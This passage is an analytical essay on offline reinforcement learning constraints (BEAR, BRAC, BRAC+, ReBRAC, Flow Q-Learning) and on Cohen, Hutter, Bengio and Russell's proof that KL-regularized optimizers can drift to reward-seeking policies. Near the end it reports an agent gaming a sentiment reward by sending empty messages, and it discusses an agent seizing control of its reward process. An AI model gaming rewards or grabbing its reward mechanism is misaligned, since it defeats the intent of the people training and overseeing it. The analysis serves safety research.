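The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is low when the policy's actions are about as similar to the demonstrators' actions as the actions within each group are to one another. BEAR trains the policy to maximize estimated value subject to an MMD of at most 0.05, and a multiplier strengthens the penalty whenever the policy exceeds that limit. The limit applies to the average over recorded situations, so the policy can meet it while departing far from the demonstrators in a few situations if it matches them closely in the rest. BEAR draws several actions from the policy and uses the one with the highest estimated value, both in the value update and when it runs after training. When it runs, selecting from p draws can by itself make an action up to p times as likely as it is under the trained policy.

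With a suitable kernel, the exact MMD is zero only when two distributions are identical, so it compares more than their supports. Kumar and colleagues argue that an estimate from a few samples mainly compares supports. In simulations, they measured the MMD between two small sets of samples from a one-dimensional Gaussian, then between Gaussian samples and samples from a uniform distribution over the Gaussian's main range. With up to about ten samples, the second MMD could be slightly lower than the first, but it grew when they widened the uniform range. They concluded that minimizing the few-sample MMD pushes a policy to stay within the behavior policy's range of actions without copying their frequencies. In training, 4 or 5 samples gave somewhat better returns than 10.

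One can work out what the small sample changes. On average,

sampled MMD² = exact MMD² + (1 − A)/n + (1 − B)/m,

where A is the average similarity of two independent actions from the policy and B is the same quantity for the demonstrators. The term with A charges the policy for spreading its actions, so a small n makes it cheaper to concentrate on a few good ones. This fits the purpose of a support constraint, but it creates no boundary between permitted and forbidden actions. BEAR's usual kernel is exp(−‖x − y‖/σ), with σ between 10 and 20. Take a standard Gaussian, σ = 10 and five samples from each side. Copying the Gaussian then gives an average MMD² of 0.041, always taking the central action gives 0.067, and always taking an action one standard deviation away gives 0.132. An ordinary action away from the center still costs more than a central one.

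These figures also suggest that the limit of 0.05 may be too low. An average MMD² of 0.041 corresponds to an MMD of about 0.2, so a policy identical to the demonstrators would exceed the limit. Such a policy would typically stay within the limit only if the actions had a standard deviation below about 0.06. This may partly explain why *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) found that training at the recommended limit almost never satisfied the constraint.

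A wide kernel also makes MMD less sensitive to a gap between two peaks. Suppose the drivers' lines are at −1 and +1 in BEAR's units, with the tree at 0. With σ = 10, the exact MMD from the drivers' true distribution is 0.307 for a policy that always drives at the tree and 0.305 for a policy that always follows one of the two lines. With σ = 0.1, the values would be 1.10 and 0.83. Kumar and colleagues call the kernel an important design decision, and report that a mixture of widths 1, 10 and 50 sometimes did better than a single width.

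### The Gaussian that supplied the comparison samples

BEAR still has to estimate β, even though the formula for MMD contains no densities. Calculating MMD requires several demonstrator actions for the same situation. In a task with continuous positions and speeds, the exact situation almost never recurs, so the record usually contains only one action for it.

Appendix D of the BEAR paper gives the solution. Kumar and colleagues fitted a parametric model to the record and drew the comparison actions from it. The model is a "tanh-Gaussian", which samples from a Gaussian and then applies the tanh function to bring each value into the permitted range between −1 and 1. They found that computing MMD on the values before tanh worked better. Those values follow a Gaussian, which always has a single peak, so BEAR's constraint refers to a single-peaked β̂.

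In the driving example, this turns a near tie into an advantage for the policy that always hits the tree. With σ = 10 again, the exact MMD to the one-peaked fit is about 0.22 for that policy and 0.33 for one that follows either line. If the measured reward also favors driving straight, nothing in the training objective discourages the crash. Drawing more samples from the Gaussian would not help, because the Gaussian itself is wrong.

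Later reviews describe dependence on an estimated behavior policy as a general weakness of methods that constrain the policy. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists it first among the challenges for these methods. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that they "can fail dramatically" when a one-peaked model represents data with several peaks.

BEAR's own experiments were unlikely to reveal this failure. The medium and optimal recordings came from agents trained with Soft Actor-Critic, which normally uses a tanh-Gaussian policy like the fitted model, so the fitted family probably contained the true behavior policy. The random recordings came from an agent that chose actions uniformly. Before the tanh is applied, uniform actions follow a logistic distribution, a single-peaked bell curve that a Gaussian approximates well. Kumar wrote in a 2019 article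 that real records often mix the behavior of different users and robots, and that it was still unclear how to learn from such mixtures.

### What the experiments measured

Kumar and colleagues tested BEAR on four simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. For each robot, they collected three datasets of one million transitions each, from a random agent, a partly trained agent of medium skill and a near-optimal agent. They trained each method with 5 random seeds and reported the average return. They compared BEAR with methods including plain behavioral cloning, BCQ, TD3 (a standard algorithm with no constraint) and a method with a KL penalty.

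BEAR beat BCQ and TD3 by large margins on the medium data, where BCQ often did about as well as plain cloning. On the optimal data, BEAR matched the recorded agent. On the random data, it exceeded the average recorded return, and TD3 often did well too. TD3's results there support the diagnosis, because a uniformly random agent gives the value estimates nearby data for most actions. BEAR also did best on Humanoid, a harder robot, with medium and random data. Its returns still sometimes declined during long training runs.

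All of these results are returns on the true reward. Kumar and colleagues did not test a faulty reward, measure a hidden cost, or compare the final policy's harm with that of the agents that produced the data. To score far above a random or half-trained agent, a policy has to take some actions much more often than that agent did. High returns on such data show that the constraint left room for improvement and kept value errors under control, but a cost bound limits the same change in action frequencies that produced the improvement.

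An ablation compared MMD with KL divergence on the medium data. To keep the comparison fair, Kumar and colleagues used a fitted behavior model for both: the KL version computed its divergence from the model, and the MMD version compared the policy with samples from it. On HalfCheetah the KL version worked well and learned faster. On Hopper and Walker2d it failed, and its value estimates tended to diverge. Extensive tuning made it stable on those two, but its returns stayed below those of MMD. Because both versions used a behavior model and the quality of that model never varied, the experiment cannot show that MMD removes the need for one or tolerates errors in it. The KL version may have done worse partly because its penalty depends on the fitted variance, which can produce the exploding gradients that Rudner and colleagues later described.

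Kumar and colleagues also tried to make the value errors depend on support alone. In ordinary training, a common action contributes more to the fitting error than a rare one, so the network fits it better. Dividing each recorded action's error by β(a|s) corrects for this, so in theory every action within the support counts equally. They tested this on two robots with medium data, using the fitted density for β, but it did not help much. They suspected that such weights have little effect on neural networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. Errors in the fitted density could also explain the result. If the fitted density for a recorded action is 0.001 instead of 0.1, the action's weight is 1,000 instead of 10. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct.

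The same weighting later appeared in policy training. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) describes InAC, a 2023 method that weights each recorded action by its estimated advantage and by the inverse of its behavior density. The trained policy then depends on how good an action seems, not on how often it appears in the data. A rare harmful action is therefore not down-weighted if its estimated advantage is high. The method also still needs the behavior density. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (2022) instead approximates a support constraint by reweighting the data, so that the policy can follow the demonstrators closely in some situations and loosely in others.

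*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) classifies support constraints as the least restrictive kind and says that the accuracy of the behavior model fundamentally limits them. The paper's alternative needs no behavior model, because its value updates consider any action within a set distance of a recorded one. But a single record is enough to admit an action and its neighbors, so a harmful action that people took once in 10,000 cases is as available to the updates as an action they took every time.

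Researchers have since tested BEAR on human data. The benchmark *D4RL* (2020) includes human demonstrations for Adroit, a simulated robotic hand that hammers a nail, opens a door, twirls a pen and moves a ball. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports significant improvements over BEAR on all four human datasets. It attributes the difficulty of these datasets to their narrow range of situations and actions, so an agent often relies on values for actions that are not in the data. Like Kumar and colleagues, it scores policies by how well they do the task, not by how much harm they do relative to the demonstrators.

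## BRAC: what changed when the divergence and the behavior model were varied

BEAR differed from earlier methods in several ways at once, so researchers could not tell from its scores which differences mattered. Wu and colleagues built behavior regularized actor critic (BRAC), a program in which each component of BEAR and its rivals can be swapped separately. Some BRAC variants keep the learned policy close to the logged data without fitting a cloned policy. Comparing these variants with the rest indirectly tests whether errors in the cloned policy matter.

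### One objective for several methods

An actor-critic method trains two networks in alternation. The critic estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action, and the actor is the policy, which learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. BRAC adds a penalty αD(π, β), where D is some measure of the divergence between two distributions and α sets the penalty's strength. In "policy regularization", only the actor's objective includes this penalty. In a "value penalty", the critic also subtracts it at every future step, so the value of a situation becomes

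V(s) = Σ γᵗ · E[reward at step t − α · D(π, β) at step t].

Suppose a plan earns 10 points at the end of 20 steps, but each step departs from what the demonstrators did and incurs a penalty of 1 point. Under policy regularization, the critic's estimate leaves out future penalties, so at every step the actor weighs 10 points against 1 and continues. Under a value penalty, the critic subtracts all 20 points of penalties (leaving discounting aside), so the actor never starts the plan. The value penalty is therefore closer to a KL budget over a whole episode, which is the kind that limits the probability of a rare event.

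In this scheme, BEAR is policy regularization with an MMD estimated from samples and an adaptive weight α. KL control, which Jaques and colleagues had applied offline to dialogue, uses the KL divergence as a value penalty.

BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning) has no penalty. It draws N candidate actions from the cloned policy, lets a second network shift each one by at most Φ, and takes the candidate with the highest estimated value. Without the shift, this would be best-of-N sampling, which can make an action at most N times as likely as it is under the clone. The shift removes that cap. In the driving example, people hit a strip one millimeter wide on the right-hand line 0.2 percent of the time. If the value estimates favored the strip, the best of ten draws from a perfect clone would hit it 2 percent of the time. With a permitted shift of five centimeters, any draw within that distance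 of the strip can be moved onto it, and the car hits it 88 percent of the time.

### Divergences with and without a cloned policy

The record usually contains only one action per situation, so Wu and colleagues sample the comparison actions for the MMD from a cloned policy, as BEAR does. The ordinary formula for KL(π‖β) requires the density of each action under β, which they also take from the clone.

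The alternative is a dual form, which expresses a divergence as the solution of a maximization problem. For the KL divergence, it is equivalent to

KL(π‖β) = max { 1 + E_π[ln h(a)] − E_β[h(a)] },

where the maximum runs over all positive functions h. For each action, the best h maximizes π(a) ln h − β(a)h. Setting the derivative π(a)/h − β(a) to zero gives h = π(a)/β(a), and substituting this into the formula gives the usual KL divergence. In practice, h is a neural network called a discriminator. Training it takes samples from the policy and actions from the record, but no densities. One recorded action per situation is enough, because the network also receives the situation as an input and both averages run over all situations.

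The dual form avoids a model of β, but it still requires estimating the density ratio, which is the best discriminator. Any other discriminator understates the divergence. Suppose people cause a disaster once in a million actions, while the policy causes it half the time and otherwise acts like people. The true divergence is 6.2 nats. The density ratio for the disaster is 500,000, but if the discriminator cannot output more than 100, the estimate is at most 2.5 nats.

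With a finite record, the estimated divergence can also be too high. If the policy takes an action unlike any in the record, no recorded action keeps h low there, and training can raise the estimate without limit. Wu and colleagues constrained the discriminator by penalizing steep gradients. The method's penalty for an unrecorded action then depends on how smooth the discriminator is, much as it would otherwise depend on how the clone generalizes.

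They also tested the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Its dual form is

W(π, β) = max { E_π[g(a)] − E_β[g(a)] },

where g may change by at most 1 per unit of distance between actions. If harm changes by at most L per unit of distance, it follows that E_π[c] ≤ E_β[c] + L·W, which is a cost bound without any density ratio. But some harms change abruptly, and a few centimeters can separate a safe pass from a crash into a tree. For the drivers in the earlier example, the distance from their true distribution is 1.00 for a policy that always hits the tree and 1.04 for one that always follows the right-hand line.

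### Four robots and their noisy recordings

Wu and colleagues used the same four simulated robots as the BEAR paper. For each robot, they trained an agent with Soft Actor-Critic until its return reached 4,000 for HalfCheetah or 1,000 for the others. They used the partly trained agent to make five datasets of one million transitions each. The first contains only the agent's own actions. In the other four, 40 percent of the transitions come from the agent with added noise, 40 percent from the agent without noise, and 20 percent from a uniformly random policy. The noise either replaces an action with a random one, with probability 0.1 or 0.3, or adds a Gaussian disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.3.

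For each variant and robot, they tried 30 settings, combining six policy learning rates with five regularization strengths. They ran the resulting policies in the simulator and kept the setting with the highest average return across the five datasets. The reported scores are averages over five random seeds.

The KL divergence performed worse than MMD when Wu and colleagues used the best settings for MMD, but the difference disappeared once they tuned KL separately. In the BEAR paper's comparison, however, KL still performed worse on Hopper and Walker2d after extensive tuning.

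### What made a difference to returns

None of the four divergences (MMD, ordinary KL, dual KL and dual Wasserstein) did consistently better or worse than the others. Every variant learned a policy clearly better than the partly trained agent, with either a value penalty or policy regularization. The value penalty usually did slightly better at its best settings but was slightly more sensitive to tuning. The dual forms also seemed more sensitive, which Wu and colleagues suggest may be because the discriminator and the policy train against each other.

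BEAR's self-adjusting weight was unnecessary, since a fixed weight did modestly better. At the recommended MMD limit of 0.05, the policy almost never satisfied the constraint, so the weight kept growing throughout training. In effect, BEAR applied a large penalty instead of enforcing a limit. A safety bound that assumes an MMD of at most 0.05 would therefore not apply to the policies this training produced.

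Some choices in the critic mattered more than the divergence did. With a single Q-network, training sometimes failed, for example on Walker2d. Two networks fixed this, and four were only marginally better than two. Among the baselines, unconstrained Soft Actor-Critic worked only on HalfCheetah, and plain cloning never beat the partly trained agent. BCQ always beat that agent but did clearly worse than a value penalty with KL. However, Wu and colleagues tuned only BCQ's learning rate and Φ, and they say that further tuning might help.

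The results also provided no evidence for the BEAR paper's argument that matching the demonstrators' support is better than matching their action frequencies. KL and Wasserstein penalties are not designed to match supports, yet they did as well as MMD. Wu and colleagues briefly tried relaxed versions of both that are designed to match supports, and saw no clear benefit. They conjecture that noise in the demonstrators' actions mostly leads to a wider variety of situations, rather than of actions within one situation. If so, the two kinds of matching differ little on this data. They expect the distinction to matter more where there are few situations, or where each decision stands alone. The trading desk is such a case because many employees face the same choice and make it differently.

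### Why the cloned policy's errors did not show

The variants that do not use a cloned policy did no better, so errors in that policy were probably not what limited returns on this data. This is not certain, because those variants use discriminators, whose own errors could have reduced returns by a similar amount.

The demonstrators were also easy to model. As in BEAR's experiments, the agent and the cloned policy were both tanh-Gaussians, so the clone could match the noise-free dataset. Adding noise made the fit worse but limited how far the clone could overestimate an action's probability. In the dataset with a replacement probability of 0.1, 24 percent of the actions are uniformly random. Suppose one joint has permitted actions from −1 to 1, and the agent's own actions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The Gaussian that best fits this mixture has a standard deviation of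 0.30, three times too wide. Yet no permitted action is more than about 5.4 times as likely under the clone as in the record, because the random actions give every permitted action some probability. Data from human demonstrators who carefully avoid an action has no such minimum. *D4RL*, which Tucker and Nachum co-wrote a few months later, makes the same distinction, noting that the model family can contain the behavior of a partly trained agent but that human behavior may fall outside it.

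Tuning can also hide an error in the clone. If a Gaussian clone has the right mean but its standard deviation is too small by a factor of 1.8, the KL penalty pulls the policy toward that mean about three times too strongly. The search included penalty weights of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, so tuning could offset the error with the next lower weight. Choosing the weight required running the policies and measuring the true reward. An engineer who needs to bound the harm has no measurement of it to tune against. If the measured reward were faulty, picking the setting with the highest return would favor penalties too weak to stop the optimizer from exploiting the fault.

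Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are impossible in a purely offline setting. They tried using the critic's values to select settings instead, but those values predicted performance poorly. In preliminary trials with smaller datasets, they had trouble finding any setting that worked consistently across random seeds. Most datasets of human demonstrations have far fewer than a million steps.

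The scores also measure only return. Suppose the demonstrators cause a disaster once in a million steps and the clone's probability for it is a thousand times too high. This error has no visible effect on return unless optimization favors the disaster and the reward counts it. The experiments had no careful demonstrators whose harm could serve as a baseline. In four of the five datasets, at least a fifth of the actions were random, so a guarantee of at most ten times the demonstrators' harm would provide little protection even if β were known exactly.

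### Recordings that mix several agents

Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna (2021), in *BRAC+*, found that the choice of divergence did matter on some datasets. They used D4RL datasets that combine recordings of a medium agent and an expert, so the same situation can have two typical actions. On these datasets for HalfCheetah and Walker2d, training with MMD failed to improve on plain cloning, while training with KL did far better. On two Hopper datasets, MMD and KL did about equally well.

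Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the gap between peaks. In their example, the behavior policy has peaks at −2 and +2, and they report that MMD favors a policy between them. This depends on the kernel. A wide Gaussian kernel favors actions near the average of the data, which lies between the peaks, but a direct calculation with the Laplacian kernel named in their figure gives the lowest MMD at the larger peak. The gap may therefore explain only part of the failure.

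BRAC+ also replaces the behavior model with a variational autoencoder that outputs a mixture of Gaussians. It trains three copies and picks one at random for each calculation. The exact density of such a model is hard to compute, so the method limits an upper bound on KL(π‖β̂) instead. Overstating the policy's divergence from the clone is a cautious error, but the bound does not cover the clone's own departure from the demonstrators. The gap between the bound and the true KL(π‖β̂) is an average over the actions that the policy takes, so it can change as the policy changes, although Zhang and colleagues treat it as a constant that the choice of threshold can absorb.

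The thresholds show how far a method may move from the clone when return is the only aim. On the combined medium and expert data, they allow 0.2 nats more than the smallest divergence the policy can achieve. They allow 3 nats more on random data and 7 nats more on HalfCheetah's medium data. A divergence of 7 nats permits density ratios with a geometric mean of about 1,100 over the policy's actions in a single decision. A budget that large puts no useful limit on the probability of an event to which the clone gives a one-in-a-thousand chance.

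On six datasets that combine several policies, BRAC+ averaged 76.3, compared with 46.9 for BEAR and 28 to 29 for the two versions of BRAC. The better behavior model may not be the reason, because the scores for BEAR and BRAC match those in D4RL, which used default settings, and BRAC+ also penalizes steep gradients in the critic. In their ablations, Zhang and colleagues varied the divergence and the gradient penalty but not the behavior model. All of their data came from artificial agents.

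### An overfitted clone

Small records bring a different problem. Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, give advice on what to do when the clone overfits. They consider the version of BRAC with a KL value penalty, in which the actor maximizes

Q(s, a) + α ln β̂(a|s),

plus a bonus for varied actions. They call this sum the conservative value and track its average over the recorded actions. If it first rises and then falls during training, they diagnose overfitting. They recommend either using a policy saved near the peak or retraining with a regularizer on both the critic and the clone, since both contribute to the sum.

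The experiment used a simulated robot that takes an object from a drawer. With 100 scripted trajectories, the conservative value rose and fell, and the policy's success eventually dropped to zero. With 200 trajectories, the conservative value was relatively stable. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, stopped the decline with 100 trajectories and gave much better policies. Because dropout was applied to both networks, the experiment cannot show how much of the problem came from the clone.

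This check detects a change during training, so a clone that is wrong from the start could pass it. For example, a single Gaussian fitted to the two groups of drivers would peak at the tree throughout training, with no rise and fall to detect. Regularization, the remedy, also affects safety because it tends to spread a clone's probability more widely. This can prevent extreme penalties on good actions, but it can also raise the probability of actions that no demonstrator took.

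### Scores on human demonstrations

*D4RL* tested BEAR, BRAC and BCQ on tasks with Adroit, a simulated robotic hand. Each human dataset contains 25 demonstrations, totaling between 5,000 and 11,310 steps. The "expert" datasets for the same tasks contain 500,000 or a million steps from an agent that imitated the human demonstrations and then improved through reinforcement learning. Random actions score 0 and that expert scores 100. The last column shows ReBRAC, a revision of BRAC that Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

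| Task and data | Cloning | BEAR | BRAC, policy only | BRAC, value penalty | BCQ | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, human | 34.4 | −1.0 | 8.1 | 0.6 | 68.9 | 103.5 |
| Hammer, human | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Door, human | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Move ball, human | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Pen, expert | 85.1 | 105.9 | −3.5 | −3.0 | 114.9 | 154.1 |
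| Hammer, expert | 125.6 | 127.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 107.2 | 133.8 |
| Door, expert | 34.9 | 103.4 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 99.0 | 104.6 |
| Move ball, expert | 101.3 | 98.6 | −0.3 | −0.4 | 41.6 | 106.6 |

BRAC's low scores on the human data are weak evidence that a bad model of human behavior was to blame, because BRAC did just as badly on the expert data. Poor tuning may be the cause, since the D4RL team used default settings with 3 seeds and Wu and colleagues had warned that BRAC needs careful tuning. The expert data are also narrow, which could have made the clone's variance collapse and the penalties explode, but the benchmark did not test this.

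BEAR, by contrast, reached about the expert's level on all four expert datasets and failed on all four human ones, though the human datasets are roughly 90 to 150 times smaller. D4RL also includes large datasets that mix the human demonstrations with runs of a policy that imitates them. On these, BEAR scored 26.5 on the pen task and about zero on the others, so more data did not help much when the added runs were imitations. On the human pen data, BEAR did far worse than plain cloning. If BEAR's clone was about as good as the plain one, a policy that stayed close to it should have scored around 34, so the value estimates or a loose constraint may have contributed as much to the low score as the clone did.

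### Penalties on distance

ReBRAC does not fit a cloned policy. Its actor maximizes

Q(s, π(s)) − b₁ · (π(s) − a)²,

where a is the recorded action and b₁ sets the strength of the penalty. The critic subtracts a similar penalty with its own strength, whereas the original BRAC used one strength for both. Tarasov and colleagues also used deeper networks, a normalization layer in the critic and, on some tasks, larger batches. They tuned the two strengths on four seeds and reported results on ten new ones.

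Even without a cloned policy, this penalty treats the demonstrators' behavior as if it had a single peak. Averaged over the actions people take in a situation, the squared distance equals (π(s) − m)² plus a constant, where m is their average action. Apart from that constant and its scale, this is the same penalty as that from a Gaussian clone with a fixed variance. For the two groups of drivers, the squared distance averages 1.01 for a policy that always hits the tree and 2.01 for one that always follows either line, so the policy that minimizes the penalty alone hits the tree.

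On the human pen data, ReBRAC scored 103.5, slightly better than the expert. An earlier method that applied the same squared penalty only to the actor scored 81.8 after Tarasov and colleagues tuned it in the same way. Most of the improvement over BRAC on this task therefore did not require the second penalty or the new network design. On the other three human datasets, ReBRAC scored about zero. A method that lowers the estimated value of unrecorded actions had the highest score in their comparison on any of those three, 9.9.

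Later methods have returned to an explicit clone but use more expressive models. *FlowRL* (2026) cites a 2025 method that applies behavior regularization to diffusion policies. *Flow Q-Learning* (Park, Li and Levine, 2025) fits a flow model to the record and trains a separate one-step policy to maximize value, with a penalty on the squared distance between the actions that the two generate from the same random noise. On average, this penalty is at least as large as the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the two policies, which is also based on squared distances between actions.

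A policy that copies a perfect flow model of the drivers goes left or right as they do and incurs no penalty, whereas ReBRAC would penalize it. But always hitting the tree still incurs an average penalty of 1.01, half as much as always following one line. Park and colleagues consider it an advantage for a penalty to account for distances between actions, and they report strong performance across 73 simulated tasks. Like other distance penalties, theirs does not limit how often the policy takes a rare action that is close to common ones.

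None of these papers varied the quality of β̂ while measuring a harm that the reward leaves out. That experiment requires knowing the demonstrators' true action probabilities, which rules out human recordings. *Minari* (2026), a library of 338 datasets, including D4RL's, publishes the script that generated each one. An experimenter could rerun one of the recorded agents, giving it a second typical action and a rare harmful one with known probabilities. They could then fit clones of different quality and compare the harm done by each optimized policy with the harm done by the agent.

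## Optimizers that exploit what an imitator cannot rule out

More records and a better model are not enough to eliminate a clone's errors. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell prove that even the best imitator that theory can define gives some probability to actions its demonstrators would never take. An optimizer under a KL constraint can base its whole policy on that probability.

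### An imitator that considers every program

The imitator is Bayesian. It starts with a list of hypotheses about how the demonstrators behave, each with a prior weight. After every recorded action, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the action, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Its prediction for the next action is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

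The list contains every computer program that outputs probabilities for the next action, given the history so far. A program of n bits has a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. This scheme, called Solomonoff induction, favors simple explanations but never discards one that fits the history. No computer can run it exactly, but theorists use it as a model of unlimited, open-minded reasoning.

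Now suppose that something happens for the first time, such as every stock exchange halting trading at once. Call this event E. Theorem 1 states that from then on, some policy earns nearly the highest possible measured reward while staying within a fixed KL divergence of the imitator. The proof constructs that policy's probability from the imitator's own hypotheses:

1. Take any program on the list. Write a copy that behaves exactly like it until E happens, and from then on searches for a policy with high measured reward and follows it.
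2. The copy is longer than the original by at most Δ bits. These bits describe the measured reward, the event E, a number that tells the search when to stop, and some fixed machinery. So the copy's prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
3. Until E happened, the two programs gave the same probability to every recorded action. The evidence has therefore left the ratio of their weights unchanged.
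4. Every program on the list has such a copy, so the copies together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight.
5. After E, the imitator gives every course of action at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The logarithm of the density ratio never exceeds Δ bits, so its average, the KL divergence, can't either.

Switching to reward-seeking therefore adds Δ bits of divergence, or 0.69Δ nats, however long the policy runs afterwards. The paper doesn't give a value for Δ, but it describes the fixed machinery as the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. If all the additions took 100 characters of eight bits each, the divergence would be about 555 nats. That is far above a sensible limit for one conversation, but an optimizer allowed to diverge by 0.05 nats per step would reach that total in about 11,000 steps.

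Step 5 limits every density ratio and not just the average, so it also applies to quantilizers, though with much less force. Suppose Δ is 100 bits and the imitator assigns the reward-seeking policy only the minimum probability, about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A 0.01-quantilizer can raise this only to 8 × 10⁻²⁹. A KL limit of 10 nats lets the optimizer follow the same policy at least 14 percent of the time, because always following it uses only 69 nats, and following it a fraction of the time uses at most that fraction of the 69.

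### Why more data barely helps

A longer record helps the imitator predict ordinary behavior, but it can't help the imitator distinguish a program from its copy, because the two differ only after an event that the record does not contain. The length of the record affects the bound mainly because the simplest event that has never happened takes longer to describe as more things happen.

Proposition 2 states that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, even log(log(log t)). The proof uses the number of the time step. "This is step number one trillion" describes an event that has never happened before, and a short program can name the number. However many steps have passed, some later number has a very short description. As an illustration, the researchers compare the simplest unprecedented event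 in the last month of your life with the simplest one in your second month.

An optimizer can wait for such an event. While it copies the imitator, its divergence is zero, so its whole budget is left for later. But the proposition does not specify how long the wait will be, and a system that runs for a year may never reach the next number with a short description. How much the argument matters in practice depends on how often the world produces simple novelties on its own. The paper gives the example of self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

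The paper treats the complexity of E as the only part of the penalty that grows with the history. Strictly, the stopping number also depends on the history, because it equals the target reward times the imitator's probability for the whole history. The paper notes that one can choose a target that makes this number simple by giving up some reward. Even without such a target, if the history contains a billion bits of surprise, writing the number to within one percent takes about 40 bits plus a little overhead. This part of the penalty grows at most roughly with the logarithm of the history's length.

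The theorem proves only that a high-reward policy fits within the constraint, where "high reward" means high according to the imitator's own model of the world. It does not show that training would find such a policy. The claim that the policy would be harmful is a separate premise, which the researchers support with earlier work arguing that an agent could permanently secure near-maximal reward by taking control of the process that sets its reward. Someone who rejects this premise can accept the theorem without expecting the policy to cause harm.

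It is also unclear how closely a neural network resembles Solomonoff induction. The paper cites Ilya Sutskever's argument that networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs. The researchers did not take this for granted, so they ran an experiment.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

The experiment used the version of Mixtral-8x7B trained only to predict text. Mixtral is an open language model that was close to the state of the art when the researchers tested it in 2024. The optimized agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral played the student. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Mixtral itself was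 also the base policy for the KL constraint.

The researchers first tried the usual method, a constant penalty per token. Once the agent found a strategy with high reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept it from learning anything. So they built a policy with a hard limit. At each token, the network outputs a fraction of the remaining budget to use, and the program mixes the network's proposed distribution with Mixtral's until the divergence equals that amount. They trained agents with total budgets of 10 and 20 nats per conversation.

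With 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages as the teacher. The student tends to reply with an empty message too, which the classifier scores as neutral, at 0.5. Many empty messages fit into 256 tokens, and the agent switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. Ten nats were too few for the agent to change the spacing or reliably keep the conversation silent, but it used nearly all of them trying, with moderate success.

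Most of the divergence came in the first few messages. After several empty lines, Mixtral itself predicts more empty lines, so continuing adds almost no divergence. Similarly, in the proof of Theorem 1, most of the divergence comes from the switch, and little is added afterwards. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations and kept the total budget fixed, the divergence per token halved. The share of empty messages stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20.

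The researchers then had GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, compare pairs of transcripts.

| Pair | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral and the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral and the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

These results come from three training runs with 20 nats and three with 10. The researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat run as insufficiently optimized because its agent earned much less reward than the others. That is reasonable for learning what a strong optimizer does with 10 nats, but it also means that one of the four 10-nat runs did not find the exploit.

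The researchers could read Mixtral's probabilities exactly, but Mixtral is only an estimate of the people who wrote its training data, so they had to guess how far the agent was from those people. An agent within 10 nats of Mixtral can put all its probability on a set of conversations that Mixtral would produce only once in e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times. The researchers find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations collected for training would show a teacher repeatedly answering a student's remarks with silence. The agent is therefore probably more than 10 nats from people, even though it is at most 10 nats from Mixtral.

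The figure of 22,000 assumes that the agent falls silent every time. A policy that fell silent in only half of its conversations could diverge from people by just 10 nats even if people fell silent in one conversation in two billion, so the guess has to be much bolder. Training text may also include blank templates and broken transcripts, in which empty lines after a speaker's name are normal. The agent's silence is good evidence that an optimizer can turn a language model towards a simple pattern with little divergence from the model, but weaker evidence about how far that pattern is from the text people write.

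The researchers concede that their experiment doesn't directly confirm the theorem, since the base model and the training were too weak. In particular, it doesn't test the claim that policies with near-maximal reward are simple *because* they are optimal. Silence happens to be both simple and well rewarded by this classifier. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* compared the result to adversarial examples, where an attacker finds a tiny change to an image that makes a classifier fail. The commenter suggested penalizing unusual high-level summaries of a text as well as unusual tokens, but said this would need testing.

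*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, published at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025, still describes all leading language models in its abstract as KL-regularized to a purely predictive base policy. Some newer training fits this description less well. *ARMOR* (2026) gives the penalty coefficient of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, as 0.001. If a penalty that weak applies to a whole response, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the response's relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. In tests on a mathematics model, *ARMOR* measures divergence from the best checkpoint so far, because performance deteriorated quickly when the penalty used the original base model as its reference. Each time the reference moves to a new checkpoint, the divergence starts again from zero, so the penalty no longer limits the total distance from a model of human text.

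### Taking the minimum over plausible hypotheses

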